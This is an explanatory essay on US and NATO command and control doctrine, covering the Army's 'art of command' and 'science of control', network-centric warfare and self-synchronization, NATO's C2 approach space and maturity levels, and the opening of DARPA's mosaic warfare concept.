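US doctrine, like British and NATO doctrine, defines command by authority, but the US Army has also described command as an art and control as a science. In its 2012 manual, the Army defined the "art of command" as using authority with creativity and skill in leading people and making timely decisions. The "science of control" consisted of the systems and procedures that improve a commander's understanding and help accomplish missions. Commanders were supposed to balance the two.

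The Army didn't conclude from this formula that people should exercise creative judgement while computers handle systems and procedures, and in 2019 it stopped defining either phrase. The formula will appeal to anyone who wants to divide work between people and machines, because it seems to support that split.

### From "command and control" to "mission command" and back

The formula was already in use before 2012. A longer reference manual the U.S. Army published on the same day lists both phrases as terms whose definitions it modifies. The journalist Ann Roosevelt reported that the first change to the Army's 2008 operations manual had already removed the terms "command and control" and "battle command", and that this put "the human in charge, not technology".

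"Mission command" replaced it and soon had three meanings. It was the approach that leaves the choice of means to subordinates. It was also a "warfighting function", the Army's name for a group of tasks and systems with a common purpose, such as intelligence or protection. And a "mission command system" was the staff, networks, computers, procedures and facilities that support a commander. Even a commander who delegated nothing would need such a system, though someone new to the phrase might expect it to encourage delegation.

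In its 2019 manual, the U.S. Army admitted that these uses had caused confusion. Leaders had different expectations of mission command, and the term was often used to mean the same as command and control. The Army therefore brought back "command and control" as the general term, with the joint definition, and kept "mission command" for its preferred way of exercising command and control. The change also aligned the Army's vocabulary with that of the other services and allied forces. The Army's announcement, *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* (Stenson and Crisco, 2019), attributes the revision to lessons learned since 2012.

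The 2019 manual's table of changed terms marks both "art of command" and "science of control" with the remark "No longer defines term", but gives no reason. The text still uses both phrases. It still says that the science of control supports the art of command, and it describes the art of command in almost the same words as the old definition. The Army seems to have decided that the phrases did not need formal definitions, not that the idea behind them was wrong.

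In the 2012 doctrine, commanders and staffs used the science of control to "overcome" constraints such as movement rates and fuel consumption. The 2019 doctrine changed the verb to "understand", which sounds more modest and seems more accurate. A planner who knows how much fuel a tank burns can work out how far it can go, but can't make it burn less just by knowing.

In both years, doctrine defined control as regulating forces and warfighting functions so that they carry out the mission as the commander intends.

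### The elements of command

The Army did change its lists of what command and control contain:

| | 2012 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Authority, decision making, leadership | Authority, responsibility, decision making, leadership |
| Control | Information, communication, structure, degree of control | Direction, feedback, information, communication |

Authority can be official or personal, much as in Pigeau and McCann's model. Official authority includes the power to enforce orders, which separates a commander from a civilian manager, but the Army warns that official authority is rarely enough by itself.

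Responsibility was part of the discussion of authority in 2012 and became a separate element of command in 2019. Commanders remain responsible even when they delegate authority. They answer for the mission, the health and discipline of their soldiers, and the use of resources. When these duties conflict, the mission comes first, then the soldiers, then the resources.

Decision making means choosing a course of action, which includes judging whether a decision is needed yet. In the analytic method, a commander and staff develop several options, compare them against set criteria and choose the best. This takes time and a lot of information. In the intuitive method, an experienced commander recognises a familiar pattern and chooses an acceptable course without looking for the ideal one. The Army advises commanders to combine the two methods when time allows.

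Leadership means influencing people by giving them purpose, direction and motivation. Commanders do this through personal example, persuasion and compulsion.

### The elements of control

Direction means communicating a decision so that it starts and governs what other units do. Commanders do this mainly through plans and orders. They also use control measures, which assign responsibilities and coordinate fire and movement.

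Feedback is the information that lets a commander compare the real situation with the plan. It is meant to show how the situation differs from the result the commander wants and whether the plan needs to change. This resembles a thermostat's loop, except that a surprising report may also lead the commander to revise what he or she expected. Feedback flows down as well as up, since subordinates need to know when the higher-level plan has changed. The Army warns that commanders whose subordinates are afraid to report bad news will work from false assumptions.

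Information, as an element of control, covers what is relevant to the commander and staff. Incomplete information may be better than none when time is short. Communication requires the receiver to understand a message well enough to act on it. The Army expects commanders to use several means of communication and to adjust how closely they control their forces when they expect to lose contact.

Two elements from 2012 disappeared from the list. One was structure, the organisation of headquarters and units. The 2012 reference manual estimates that a commander can effectively control two to five subordinate headquarters. If no commander has more than five subordinates, a force of 125 small units needs 25 commanders directly above the units, 5 above those and 1 at the top, or 31 in all. Anyone who wants a force of many small units has to staff these layers, accept less control, or find a way for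 each commander to handle more subordinates.

The degree of control is how tightly a commander should direct subordinates. The Army's 2012 manuals listed it as part of the science of control, but also among the decisions that require a commander's judgement and so belong to the art of command. In 2019 the Army resolved this by making the choice of how much control to use part of the art of command.

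An example in the 2019 manual shows why a formula for this choice would be hard to write. In May 1940 German armoured forces had to follow detailed march tables through the Ardennes forest, where one unit's delay could hold up the whole column. On the second day General von Kleist blamed the trouble on independent decisions by lower-level leaders, and threatened offenders with the death penalty if the trouble got worse. Once the troops were fighting along the Meuse, the army wanted to cross as fast as possible and expected the same leaders to use their initiative continuously.

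### Art and science on both sides

The Army claims only that command is more art than science and control more science than art. Decision making, an element of command, involves both. Movement rates, fuel consumption and weapons effects can be calculated, but leadership and uncertainty about the enemy cannot. Control also needs some art, because commanders have to judge what their subordinates can do and anticipate where friction will delay them.

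The definitions also overlap. The Army includes responsibility for "organizing, directing, coordinating, and controlling" forces in command, yet it lists direction as the first element of control. The two can be partly reconciled, since commanders make decisions as part of command and communicate them as part of control. But if control means transmitting a commander's decisions, the definition leaves largely open who may make the smaller decisions that follow from them.

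### The Marine Corps and the Air Force

The Marine Corps manual, MCDP 6, separates the two differently. Command is deciding what needs to be done and directing or influencing other people, while control is the feedback that helps the commander make a better next decision. According to the manual, commanders influence subordinates through orders and subordinates influence commanders through reports, so the whole force comes under control as it adapts to the situation. The manual rejects the view that a commander stands above the force and imposes control on it.

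By 2019 the Army had moved towards this view, making feedback a separate element and describing control as reciprocal. But the Army still counts direction as control, whereas the Marine Corps counts it as command. In the convoy example, both services would class a report that the unknown vessel has turned towards the merchant ships as control. The Marines would class an order recalling the drone from the strait as command, while the Army would call the decision command and sending the order control. Software that only collected and compared reports would fit the Marine idea of control well, but software that redirected the drone would go beyond it.

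The Air Force is more concerned with where commanders and staffs work. Its older formula was "centralised control and decentralised execution", which continued the 1943 preference for keeping aircraft under one air commander. In 2021 it changed this to centralised command, distributed control and decentralised execution. One commander keeps overall authority over the air operation. Subordinate headquarters, which may be far apart, can take over planning and coordination. The crews and units carrying out the missions decide how to respond to what they find.

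The change makes sense if an enemy can destroy a large air operations centre or cut its communications. It also shows how loosely American doctrine uses the word "control". The old formula centralised control and the new one distributes it, because "command" now covers part of what "control" used to mean. Control can also include more in Air Force doctrine than in Marine doctrine. If the air commander authorised a regional headquarters to coordinate the drones around the convoy, that headquarters might itself decide to move one of them.

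Joint doctrine adds another meaning, since "operational control" and "tactical control" are levels of legal authority over forces. Officers from different services who each followed their own doctrine would therefore interpret a proposal to give "control" to machines differently.

### What does "science" claim?

Calling control a science could mean that someone with the right data and formulas can calculate the correct action, or only that people can measure much of what matters and teach others how to deal with it.

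Control in the first sense lends itself to automation. Computers calculate faster and more accurately than staffs, so if control were only calculation, there would be little reason to keep people in it. If command were also only art, the result would be close to human command and machine control.

The second meaning gives no such reason, because people can measure and teach many things they cannot calculate. A staff college can teach officers to write clear reports, and a headquarters can measure how long those reports take to arrive. Neither the teaching nor the measurement provides a formula for deciding which report to believe when two conflict.

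The Army's wording supports the second meaning for control as a whole. Control relies on "objectivity, facts, empirical methods, and analysis", and the 2019 manual applies these to the aspects of operations that commanders and staffs can analyse and measure. It also says that machines, calculations or processes cannot precisely control war. The science of control covers constraints such as rules of engagement and other legal considerations. Officers can learn these rules and check a plan against them, but someone still has to judge whether an approaching vessel's behaviour permits the use of force.

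Parts of control do fit the first meaning. Suppose the drone in the convoy example can stay in the air for ten hours, the strait is two hours away, and its orders require a one-hour reserve of fuel. It can search for 10 − (2 × 2) − 1 = 5 hours. This calculation requires no military judgement. Deciding whether the search justifies using up the reserve does, because it means accepting a greater risk of losing the drone.

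Command also involves calculation, which makes the slogan a poor guide to automation. Suppose a staff using the analytic method of decision making scores course A at 3 for speed and 1 for safety, and course B at 1 for speed and 2 for safety. A wins by 4 to 3 if the two criteria count equally, but B wins by 7 to 6 if safety counts three times as much as speed. A computer could do the arithmetic, and perhaps suggest the scores, but the result depends on how much the commander cares about safety. The Army treats this comparison as part of command, even though much of it is more mechanical than deciding which report to trust.

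So the Army's account supports giving machines particular calculations, whether for command or control, but not everything labeled "control".

The Army also claims that command "depends on actions only human beings can perform". This claim is about ability, so better machines could weaken it. The definition of command gives a stronger reason for excluding machines. Command is lawful authority that a person holds by rank or assignment, and the Army gives it to an individual, never to an institution or group. A program has no rank or legal authority, so it would not be a commander even if it became very skilled at the art of command.

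### Current editions and AI

The 2019 edition still appears to be the Army's main manual on command and control in late 2026. Its opening chapter gives technology a supporting role. Networks relieve staffs of handling routine data, but people are the most important part of the command and control system because technology cannot support command and control without trained personnel. The Marine Corps manual, from 1996, also appears to remain in force. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force doctrine realigns to create a more lethal resilient force* announces a newer command and control publication, AFDP 3-0.1, which replaces AFDP 3-30 and covers the subject in the context of mission command.

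More recent Army changes have mostly concerned headquarters. The U.S. Army's *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs* describes a revised field manual, FM 6-0, with chapters on people, processes, networks and command posts. In *ADN 1-26 Evolving the Command Post to Employ C2 Nodes*, a video on a new doctrine note, Stenson (2026) explains how to replace one large headquarters with several smaller ones that are harder to find and destroy. These changes affect the equipment and layout of command and control more than they affect which decisions software may make.

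Discussion of AI is more advanced outside the manuals. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, a 2025 article from the US Army War College, proposes using AI to condense battlefield information while preserving the autonomy of frontline commanders. The Army classes information as an element of control, so this would automate part of control. It might still affect command, since a commander cannot weigh a report that the software has left out.

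In December 2025, Heininger wrote in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* that the effect of AI on soldiers and commanders at the tactical edge was "still taking shape". The U.S. Army's *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* reports that doctrine writers have begun using AI to try to shorten a process that has traditionally taken years.

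## What did network-centric warfare change?

In the late 1990s several American officers and defence officials argued that units could do much of their own coordinating if they all saw the same picture of the battle. They called this network-centric warfare. Cebrowski, a vice admiral in the US Navy, and Garstka presented it in *Network Centric Warfare* (1998), an article in Proceedings, the magazine of the US Naval Institute. Alberts, Garstka and Stein developed the idea at length in a 1999 book of the same title.

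They contrasted a networked force with a "platform-centric" one, in which each ship, aircraft or tank relies mainly on what its own sensors detect and what its crew hears over the radio. Their proposal also addressed a drawback of van Creveld's self-contained units, which find it hard to help one another. Networked units would decide for themselves and still know when a neighbour needed help.

### From a network to better results

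According to AFCEA, an American association for military communications and electronics, the Pentagon told Congress in 2001 that a well-networked force shares more information. Sharing and collaboration would improve that information and give units a common awareness of the situation. Units could then coordinate themselves and command would be faster, making the force much more effective.

Networking lets units use the full range of their weapons. Suppose a ship's missiles can fly 100 kilometres but its radar can identify targets only out to 40. The ship can't safely fire at anything farther away unless something else, such as a distant drone, sends it a precise enough track of the target.

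Sharing information also makes it more likely that someone has the fact a planner needs. Alberts and colleagues suppose that each source has a 5 per cent chance of holding it. With *n* sources, the chance that at least one has it is 1 − 0.95^*n*, or about 23 per cent for five sources, 40 per cent for ten and 72 per cent for twenty-five. The formula assumes that the sources are independent. Twenty-five units that all rely on the same satellite would be little more likely to have the fact than one unit. The planner also still has to notice the fact among everything else that arrives.

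Shared awareness means units have much the same understanding of where everyone is and what the commander wants. *An Emerging Military Response to the Information Age* calls for it at all levels of command, so a company commander would see far more than the local fight.

### Coordination from below

Self-synchronization turns awareness into action. *Enablers of Self-Synchronization for Network-Centric Operations* (Kleinman, Hocevar and colleagues, 2001) describes it as a well-informed force's ability to organise complex activities from the bottom up. It requires unity of effort, a clear commander's intent and carefully written rules of engagement.

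Alberts and colleagues break self-synchronization into four elements: two or more well-networked units, shared awareness, a set of rules, and a useful way for the units to interact. The rules describe the result units should aim for in various situations. Shared awareness lets them recognize when one of those situations has arisen.

In the convoy example, suppose separate crews operate the drone and the boat. Both see the unknown vessel turn towards the merchant ships, and both know that protecting the convoy comes first. Without any orders from headquarters, the drone's crew breaks off the search and heads back, and the boat's crew sees the drone coming and moves to cover the other side of the convoy.

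Alberts and colleagues thought self-synchronization would not suit some military relationships, but they saw significant potential for it in supporting services such as logistics and artillery. If tanks automatically reported their fuel and ammunition, for example, a supply unit could send more before anyone asked.

The network and the rules in such a force are still control structures, and somebody has to design them. But the units do much of the monitoring and correcting that a headquarters would otherwise do, which leaves senior commanders more time to look ahead. Alberts and colleagues hoped that the behaviour of the whole force would emerge from the commander's intent, good information and few constraints. Pigeau and McCann later thought this kind of coordination too uncertain to rely on alone.

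Self-synchronization also goes further than mission command, which lets subordinates choose how to carry out a task but not which task to carry out. Alberts and colleagues describe Army experiments at Fort Hood in which platoons and companies explored changing their own tasks. American joint doctrine treats assigning missions as part of command, so these units were taking over some command as well as some control. A commander could authorise this in advance by writing rules for when a unit may change its task, but the unit would still have to judge whether the rules applied.

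### What the early trials found

The clearest early evidence came from air combat. The US Air Force compared F-15C fighters with and without data links. The links showed pilots where friendly and enemy aircraft were, what weapons their own side carried, and who was already attacking whom. With the links, the kill ratio (enemy aircraft shot down for each friendly loss) more than doubled. This is good evidence that sharing such information helps fighter pilots, but weaker evidence about land warfare, where enemies can hide more easily and are harder to tell apart from civilians.

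Fleet Battle Experiment Delta, in October 1998, came closest to testing self-synchronization. It used real and simulated forces in South Korea, where the defenders had to stop hundreds of North Korean special operations boats. Army helicopters, Navy patrol aircraft, gunships and other aircraft shared one picture of the situation and coordinated among themselves. Alberts and colleagues report that the number of boats getting through fell by an order of magnitude and that the defenders needed half the usual time. They don't say how many trials produced these results. The task also suited self-synchronization unusually well, because everyone agreed that the boats were the enemy and had to be stopped.

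A US Army experiment with a digitised division led to larger claims. The division killed more than twice as many enemies in half the time, over more than three times the area and with 25 per cent fewer combat vehicles and other platforms. The time needed to prepare a divisional plan fell from 72 hours to 12, and the time needed to answer a call for artillery fire fell from three minutes to half a minute. Faster planning helps a headquarters that keeps every decision for itself as much as one that delegates, so the shorter planning time is little evidence either way about self-synchronization.

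An analysis of attacks on enemy air defences also does not show what networking would have achieved alone. With the existing arrangements, American aircraft destroyed almost no missile sites. With better networking and an additional type of missile, the force destroyed nearly all of them. Alberts and colleagues attribute this result to the added missile, which also required changes in organisation and doctrine.

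Cebrowski later led the Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation. In his foreword to the office's *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare*, he called the recent progress in Afghanistan and Iraq "most encouraging". He was not a neutral judge, and success against much weaker opponents could not show how well network-centric warfare would work against an enemy able to attack the network.

### Jamming, misunderstanding and interference

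The most obvious objection is that an enemy can jam or break into a network. Alberts and colleagues admitted that American forces were already "far too vulnerable for comfort" and that nobody knew whether network-centric warfare would increase or reduce the danger. They wanted to test proposed systems against information attacks. If the links failed, self-synchronizing units could fall back on the commander's intent and their rules, but they would lose sight of what their neighbours were doing. The drone's crew might return to the convoy without knowing that the boat had driven the vessel away.

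Units can also have the same data and draw different conclusions. One crew may take the vessel's turn for an attack while another thinks it is avoiding a sandbank. The crews then differ in what Boyd called orientation. Agreement can also cause trouble, because crews that all decide to respond to the same threat may leave their posts at once. Alberts and colleagues recognised the danger of information overload and wanted more training and better tools for interpreting information, but training crews takes much longer than connecting their screens.

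A senior commander who can see everything may be tempted to decide everything, as commanders in helicopters did in Vietnam. The Strategy Bridge criticises what it calls "synchronization warfare", in which a commander uses sensors, communications and detailed procedures as a feedback system to regulate every subordinate unit. It compares this to a computer that sets the thermostat in every room of a building from the penthouse. The technology is much the same as in network-centric warfare, but it is used to send information up to the commander and corrections back down to the units.

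In *War Isn't A Rational Business*, T. X. Hammes, a Marine colonel, objected more broadly to Cebrowski and Garstka's prediction that networked forces would dominate the battlefield so completely that their enemies would have to submit, and to their use of business studies as support. A supermarket can learn a lot from its sales records, but its competitors don't normally destroy its tills or feed them false data, as an enemy may do to a military network. Alberts and colleagues accepted that business is not warfare and said they drew on it only for hypotheses. That is a reasonable use of business examples, but it means the argument depends mostly on the military trials.

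### Did it centralise decisions or push them down?

Network-centric warfare now has a reputation for centralising decisions, which its founders would probably dispute. In *Mosaic Warfare*, the study that proposed human command and machine control, Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020) say that it tried to improve American decisions by centralising them, citing Cebrowski and Garstka's 1998 article. In their account, it relied on theatre commanders, who direct operations across a whole region, being able to see everything and communicate with all their forces.

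The founders of network-centric warfare largely argued for decentralizing decisions. Cebrowski and Garstka wanted self-synchronization to recover the combat power that forces lose while they wait for a headquarters to coordinate them. Alberts and colleagues rejected central decision-making as a goal. They accepted that one person with all the information, and enough time to process and transmit it, could in theory find the best assignment of weapons to targets, but they thought real battles were too complex and too fast for this. They saw the power of networks in "empowering all the decision makers in the battlespace rather than just a few", and expected decisions to move closer to the front.

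One of their examples shows how better information can move a decision to people lower in the chain of command. The F-14A fighter entered service in 1972 with a radar that gave its crew a much clearer picture than crews of earlier fighters had. For six years, Navy controllers still directed F-14A crews to their targets. In a 1978 exercise, F-14A crews were tracking Australian F-111s when a controller on a ship sent them after aircraft that did not exist. The Navy then changed its doctrine to "command by negation", under which crews could engage targets on their own judgement unless a commander told them otherwise.

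In other examples from the same book, decisions moved upwards or into software. The Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability combined radar data from several ships and aircraft. In one mode, the air defence commander controlled every connected weapon. In another, software assigned weapons to targets, because a person could not make so many decisions in the time available. In a 1998 Air Force experiment, a B-1B bomber took off without specific targets and received them from a command centre on the way. Alberts and colleagues also imagined cheap weapons that would carry out decisions made in the network and "only need to know how to obey".

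Clark and colleagues are wrong about what the founders of network-centric warfare wanted, but right that networks can centralise decisions. A network gives more people enough information to make a decision, but doesn't determine who is allowed to make it. In Iraq, McChrystal used shared information to delegate more, but another commander could have used the same information to approve every raid personally.

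Clark and colleagues have a stronger case when they say that network-centric warfare assumed too much clarity. Alberts and colleagues wrote that fog and friction would always be part of war, but they expected information technology to reduce both so much that militaries could rethink practices developed to cope with them, such as keeping reserves and massing forces. World Politics Review's *Over the Horizon* goes further than they did when it describes network-centric warfare as a promise to eliminate the fog of war. Self-synchronization also requires units to keep sharing a reasonably accurate picture, and an enemy with good jammers will try to prevent that.

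### What mosaic warfare kept and replaced

Mosaic warfare kept many of the main ideas of network-centric warfare. Alberts and colleagues wanted to spread forces out, take sensors and weapons off large, expensive platforms, and link many cheaper units. They suggested that future organisations might exist for minutes or months to do one set of tasks and then release their units for other work. Mosaic warfare has a similar idea of combining and recombining small units. Both concepts also rely on faster decisions as a major source of advantage.

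Clark and colleagues claim that mosaic warfare also differs in aiming to degrade the enemy's decisions as well as improve American ones. This is mostly a change of emphasis, because Alberts and colleagues had also wanted to reduce what the enemy could see, and to strike so many important targets so quickly that the enemy ran out of workable options.

The larger change is in how a commander manages so many units. Alberts and colleagues thought that adding layers of headquarters to manage more units would make a force too slow, so their main answer was to let units coordinate with one another. Clark and colleagues expect theatre-wide communications to fail under attack, and want AI to help commanders manage fast and complicated operations. In their proposal, software matches units to tasks, doing much of the adjusting that people in a self-synchronizing force would do among themselves.

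Alberts and colleagues insisted that network-centric warfare did not mean handing the battle over to the network, but they thought human decision makers would be overwhelmed once requests for fire and available weapons became too numerous. The Navy had already tried automated pairing of weapons with targets in a fleet experiment. Mosaic warfare extends this automation to choosing which units should do which tasks.

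In the convoy example, this would change who has to understand the purpose of the mission. In a self-synchronizing force, the drone's crew has to know why the convoy matters to decide when to abandon the strait. If software makes the match, the crew may need to know only where to go next, but the commander has to have specified the purpose in enough detail for the software to send them to the right place.

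## How does NATO research describe command and control?

People who disagree about whether network-centric warfare centralised decisions may mean different things by "centralised". A headquarters can keep decisions, information or both to itself. In the 2000s, two NATO research groups, SAS-050 and SAS-065, developed a way to describe the two separately. David Alberts, one of the founders of network-centric warfare, chaired SAS-065.

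### The C2 approach space

Alberts and Hayes (2006), in *Understanding Command and Control*, describe any way of doing C2 by three dimensions, which they worked out with SAS-050.

- The allocation of decision rights is who is entitled to make which choices. A person or organisation has a decision right when others accept them as the authority on that choice, whether because of law, role, merit or force of personality.
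- Patterns of interaction are who deals with whom, how often and how freely.
- The distribution of information is who has, or can get, the information that the work requires.

The three dimensions form a cube called the "C2 approach space". In one corner, a single person decides everything, people deal with one another only along fixed lines, and a few people hold all the information. In the opposite corner, decisions, contacts and information are spread widely.

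The British army at the Somme belongs near the first corner because it had a fixed timetable and little news from the front. McChrystal's units in Iraq belong much nearer the second corner, though not in it, because they still had a general in charge.

Describing a force along three dimensions is more precise than calling it "decentralised". If every ship in a fleet sees the same radar picture but only the admiral may order fire, information is widely shared but decision rights are centralised.

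Alberts and Hayes position an organisation by how it actually operates, which may differ from its doctrine. That position can shift during an operation. A unit caught in an ambush, for example, reacts at once, outside the plan if necessary, and tells headquarters afterwards. It thereby takes over decisions that formally belonged higher up.

### Five ways of working together

SAS-065, which NATO formed in 2006, adapted the cube to coalitions. Armies, police forces, governments and charities often work in the same place without a common commander. The group therefore changed the first dimension to the decision rights that participants give up to "the collective", meaning all of them together. It then described five approaches:

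| Approach | Decision rights given to the collective | Interaction between participants | Information shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicted | None | None | None |
| De-conflicted | Setting limits that keep participants out of each other's way | Very limited and occasional | Limits and boundaries |
| Coordinated | Linking separate plans | Limited but regular | Whatever concerns the linked activities |
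| Collaborative | Making one shared plan | Broad and almost continuous | Whatever concerns the shared work |
| Edge | No fixed allocation, as rights shift with the situation | Unlimited, as required | All relevant information, open to everyone |

Suppose two navies with no common commander are protecting merchant ships in the same strait. Under conflicted C2, each ignores the other. Both may chase the same suspicious vessel, or one may mistake the other's drone for an enemy's. Under de-conflicted C2, they draw a line across the strait and each stays on its own side. This takes little communication, but SAS-065 warned that such boundaries are slow to change and become weak points that need protecting.

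Under coordinated C2, the navies link their plans, so that one navy's boat is waiting when the other's drone follows a vessel up to the line. Under collaborative C2, they write a single plan, pool some of their boats and drones, and depend on each other to carry it out. Each navy then regains the right to plan its own part and adjust it in consultation with the other.

Under edge C2, nobody fixes in advance who decides what. The crews best placed to deal with a threat form a group and disband afterwards, using the self-synchronization that advocates of network-centric warfare had promised. They may let one captain make all the decisions for a while, which would look like a hierarchy from outside, but the other crews keep their decision rights.

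### Why the highest level isn't always best

SAS-065 used these approaches to define five levels of "C2 maturity". Each level is the set of approaches that a group of organisations can use. A level 1 group has only conflicted C2, and a level 2 group has only de-conflicted C2. Level 3 adds coordinated C2 to de-conflicted, level 4 adds collaborative, and level 5 adds edge. A level 5 group therefore has four approaches, and it has to recognise which one suits the situation and change to it in time.

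The right choice depends largely on whether the participants can split up the task. If the parts don't affect one another, de-conflicting is enough. If they affect one another a little, the participants need to coordinate, and if a lot, to collaborate. SAS-065 recommended edge C2 for situations that are complex, uncertain and changing fast. Van Creveld had advised dividing a task into self-contained parts, and the NATO model also addresses tasks that don't divide so neatly.

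More maturity requires money for networks, and time for training and reaching a shared understanding. If a line across the strait keeps both navies safe and effective, writing a joint plan wastes effort. SAS-065 called the level of maturity that a situation requires "requisite maturity". According to an annex by a later NATO group, SAS-065 came to see that edge C2 is not always the best approach.

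SAS-065 supported this idea by comparing two disasters. It rated the response to flooding on the River Elbe in Germany as coordinated, which it judged to be enough for a fairly small disaster. Parts of the response to the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami were also coordinated, but this was not enough there.

The comparison is plausible but weak as a test. Members of SAS-065 assigned the ratings themselves, after the events, using sources that mostly weren't written to evaluate C2. They also used the same five labels to rate each response's effectiveness. Knowing that the tsunami response had gone badly could easily have affected how they rated its C2.

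A group may still want more maturity than it needs at first. SAS-065 suggested that staying in an edge approach might be easier than switching to one in a crisis, though it called this a hypothesis that needed testing. Stewart similarly argued, on theoretical grounds, that a decentralised force can centralise for a time, but a centralised force cannot readily do the reverse because it lacks the necessary trust and experience. He also warned that a decentralised force is expensive and slow to create.

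### Do edge groups perform better?

SAS-065 looked for experimental evidence in ELICIT, an online platform for studying how groups share information. In a typical trial, 17 people try to work out who will carry out a terrorist attack, what the target is, and where and when it will happen. The software gives each participant some of the facts, for example that a certain group attacks only at night. Nobody receives enough to solve the problem alone, so participants have to send facts to one another or post them on four websites.

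The trials compared two kinds of group. In a hierarchical group, four teams of four each worked on one part of the problem. Each team had a leader and could see only its own website, while a coordinator above the teams could see all four websites. An edge group had no teams or leaders, and everyone could see every website.

SAS-065 analysed 37 trials from the United States, Portugal and Singapore, split almost evenly between the two kinds of group. Edge groups were more likely to solve the problem, solved it faster, shared more information and used fewer person-minutes per correct attempt. They generally needed fewer actions too, but that difference was significant only at the 80 per cent level, not the usual 95. When the organisers used a harder set of facts, edge groups' performance fell less.

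These results are better evidence about sharing information than about command. Participants could send each other only facts, so a team leader could not give an order, ask for a report or explain a purpose. The main practical difference between the groups was that most members of a hierarchical group could see one website, while members of an edge group could see four. People would be expected to solve a puzzle faster when they can see more of it. The puzzle also had one right answer, and nobody had to decide what to risk or whom to leave unprotected.

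A series of British wargames came closer to real command. Officers first fought with a traditional hierarchy in which each formation had its own area. They then used task groups organised by function, which shared resources and worked in overlapping areas. SAS-065 rated the hierarchy as coordinated and the task groups as mostly collaborative.

The task groups had greater unity of effort and planned further ahead, and the team playing the enemy thought they worked at a higher tempo. But the hierarchy was less stressful, needed less communication and gave the divisional headquarters firmer control. The games were too short to show which arrangement would do better over a whole campaign. The officers also knew the hierarchy much better, which probably explains some of its advantages, so the task groups might have improved with practice.

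### C2 agility

Later NATO groups concentrated on the ability to change approach. SAS-085's *C2 Agility* defined agility as the ability to bring about, cope with or exploit changes in circumstances. The two navies would show C2 agility if they kept to their own sides of the line on quiet days, switched to a shared plan when attacks began, and returned to their own sides when the attacks stopped.

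SAS-085 considered its model of C2 agility substantially validated. NATO then formed another group, SAS-104, to make researchers and operational staffs more aware of the theory, which suggests it had not yet affected practice much. In *C2 Agility: Next Steps*, SAS-104 also called for more work on applying the theory to cyber and information operations.

### Command as a list of functions

The approach space describes how people carry out C2. Alberts and Hayes also list what C2 has to achieve:

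- setting the intent, or goal
- giving out roles and responsibilities, and settling how the participants relate to one another
- laying down rules and limits
- keeping track of events and of how well the work is going
- motivating people and building trust
- training and educating them
- finding and allocating resources, which Alberts and Hayes call provisioning

The list does not specify who performs each function. Alberts and Hayes illustrate this with a room whose temperature a thermostat controls. If someone removes the thermostat and lets the occupants adjust the heating, fans and windows themselves, one may open a window while another turns up the heat. They then have to decide what they want, either by negotiating or by letting one person choose. Either way, they establish intent without anyone having to appoint a commander first.

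Alberts and Hayes prefer "intent" to "commander's intent" because, in a coalition, the goal may come from consultation among several governments. They also insist that intent include a position on risk, which the official American definition of commander's intent treated as optional.

A list of functions helps analysts judge C2 separately from the result of a mission, which can also depend on the size of the force and the strength of its enemy. Success is also a poor measure of C2 because command includes choosing the mission, so a timid commander could succeed every time by attempting very little.

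Alberts and Hayes separate command from control partly by time. Command sets the intent and the starting conditions, including roles, limits and resources. Later changes to the intent are also command, but changing roles or moving resources at that stage is control. Recalling the drone from the strait to protect the convoy would therefore be control if the commander's intent stayed the same. Pigeau and McCann would call it command if no existing plan covered it.

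This definition of control is broad and rather odd. Giving the drone its task in the morning would be command, but changing that task at noon would be control, even if both decisions took the same judgement and put the same ships at risk. Whether a change counts as control also depends on how broadly the commander words the intent. If the intent is "protect shipping in the region", almost any later change is control. If it is "protect the convoy and search the strait", abandoning the search changes the intent and is therefore command.

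### "Focus and convergence"

In 2007, according to NATO's maturity report, Alberts suggested that the term "focus" replace "command" for complex operations involving soldiers and civilians, and that "convergence" replace "control" where control is not realistic.

A general can't order a charity to take food to a particular village, but soldiers and aid workers can agree that the village needs food (focus) and adjust their deliveries until it has enough (convergence). Both terms describe a result the participants want without implying that one of them is in charge.

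Alberts and Hayes complained in 2006 that the term "command and control" came with too many old assumptions. Curts and Campbell suggested in the same year that it might be a relic, but they were more worried that militaries would come to rely on automation instead of training, experience and autonomy. The term is still in use, even in the titles of NATO's later research on agility.

### Who is responsible?

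Treating command as a set of functions makes it easier to study. An analyst can ask who set the goal, who assigned the roles and who noticed that the plan was failing, and the answer may be different each time. But this makes it harder to find the person responsible for the outcome. Suppose crews from both navies agree to leave the strait, and an enemy then lays a mine there that sinks a merchant ship. Each crew could blame the other, and both could blame everyone who knew about the decision and didn't object. Under American doctrine, a commander would be responsible for the whole operation, but edge C2 may not have such a commander.

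The British wargames showed a milder form of this problem. The functional task groups needed clearer responsibility for jobs that fell between them, such as guarding the rear area and moving supplies. They were also more willing to make their missions easier by defining them narrowly.

However, clear boundaries can still leave important work undone. In Bosnia, NATO and the United Nations had sharply separate mandates, and NATO troops kept to theirs by refusing to do police work, even when crimes, some of them by local police, were undermining the mission. In Kosovo, NATO made sure somebody provided police services. SAS-065 traced much of the difference to how the organisations had allocated decision rights.

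Coalitions also lacked a single commander long before SAS-065 described them, so the model can hardly have caused this. It seems best to use the functional account alongside the official definitions, because a military needs to know both whether it has a properly designated commander and how well command and control is working. Alberts and Hayes accept that an observer can use the Pentagon's definition to check the first, but they object that it gives no good way to tell the second.

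Software makes the difference between formal and actual decision rights more important. Alberts and Hayes give these rights to "individuals or organizations", which seems to exclude machines, but they also want analysts to look at who decides in practice. If a staff accepts every boat assignment a program proposes, the staff has the formal right to decide, but the program effectively chooses. NATO (2026) describes "speed and agility in decision-making" as an imperative, and a staff under that pressure may struggle to take the time to disagree.

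## How would human command and machine control work?

In their 2020 study, Clark and colleagues propose that people should decide what a force does and software should work out which units do it. Their reasoning is that people are flexible and creative, while machines are fast and can deal with large numbers of units. They designed this division for mosaic warfare, in which a force has so many small parts that a commander and staff would struggle to manage them unaided.

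### A force made of small pieces

DARPA's Strategic Technology Office introduced the concept of mosaic warfare in August 2017. Its *Strategic Technology Office Outlines Vision for "Mosaic Warfare"* (2017) argues that advanced satellites, stealth aircraft and precision weapons no longer gave the United States as much of an advantage, because other countries could obtain comparable technology. New systems of this kind could also take decades to develop, and losing one was a serious setback. The office wanted simpler, cheaper systems that a force could link together in many ways and whose loss it could withstand.

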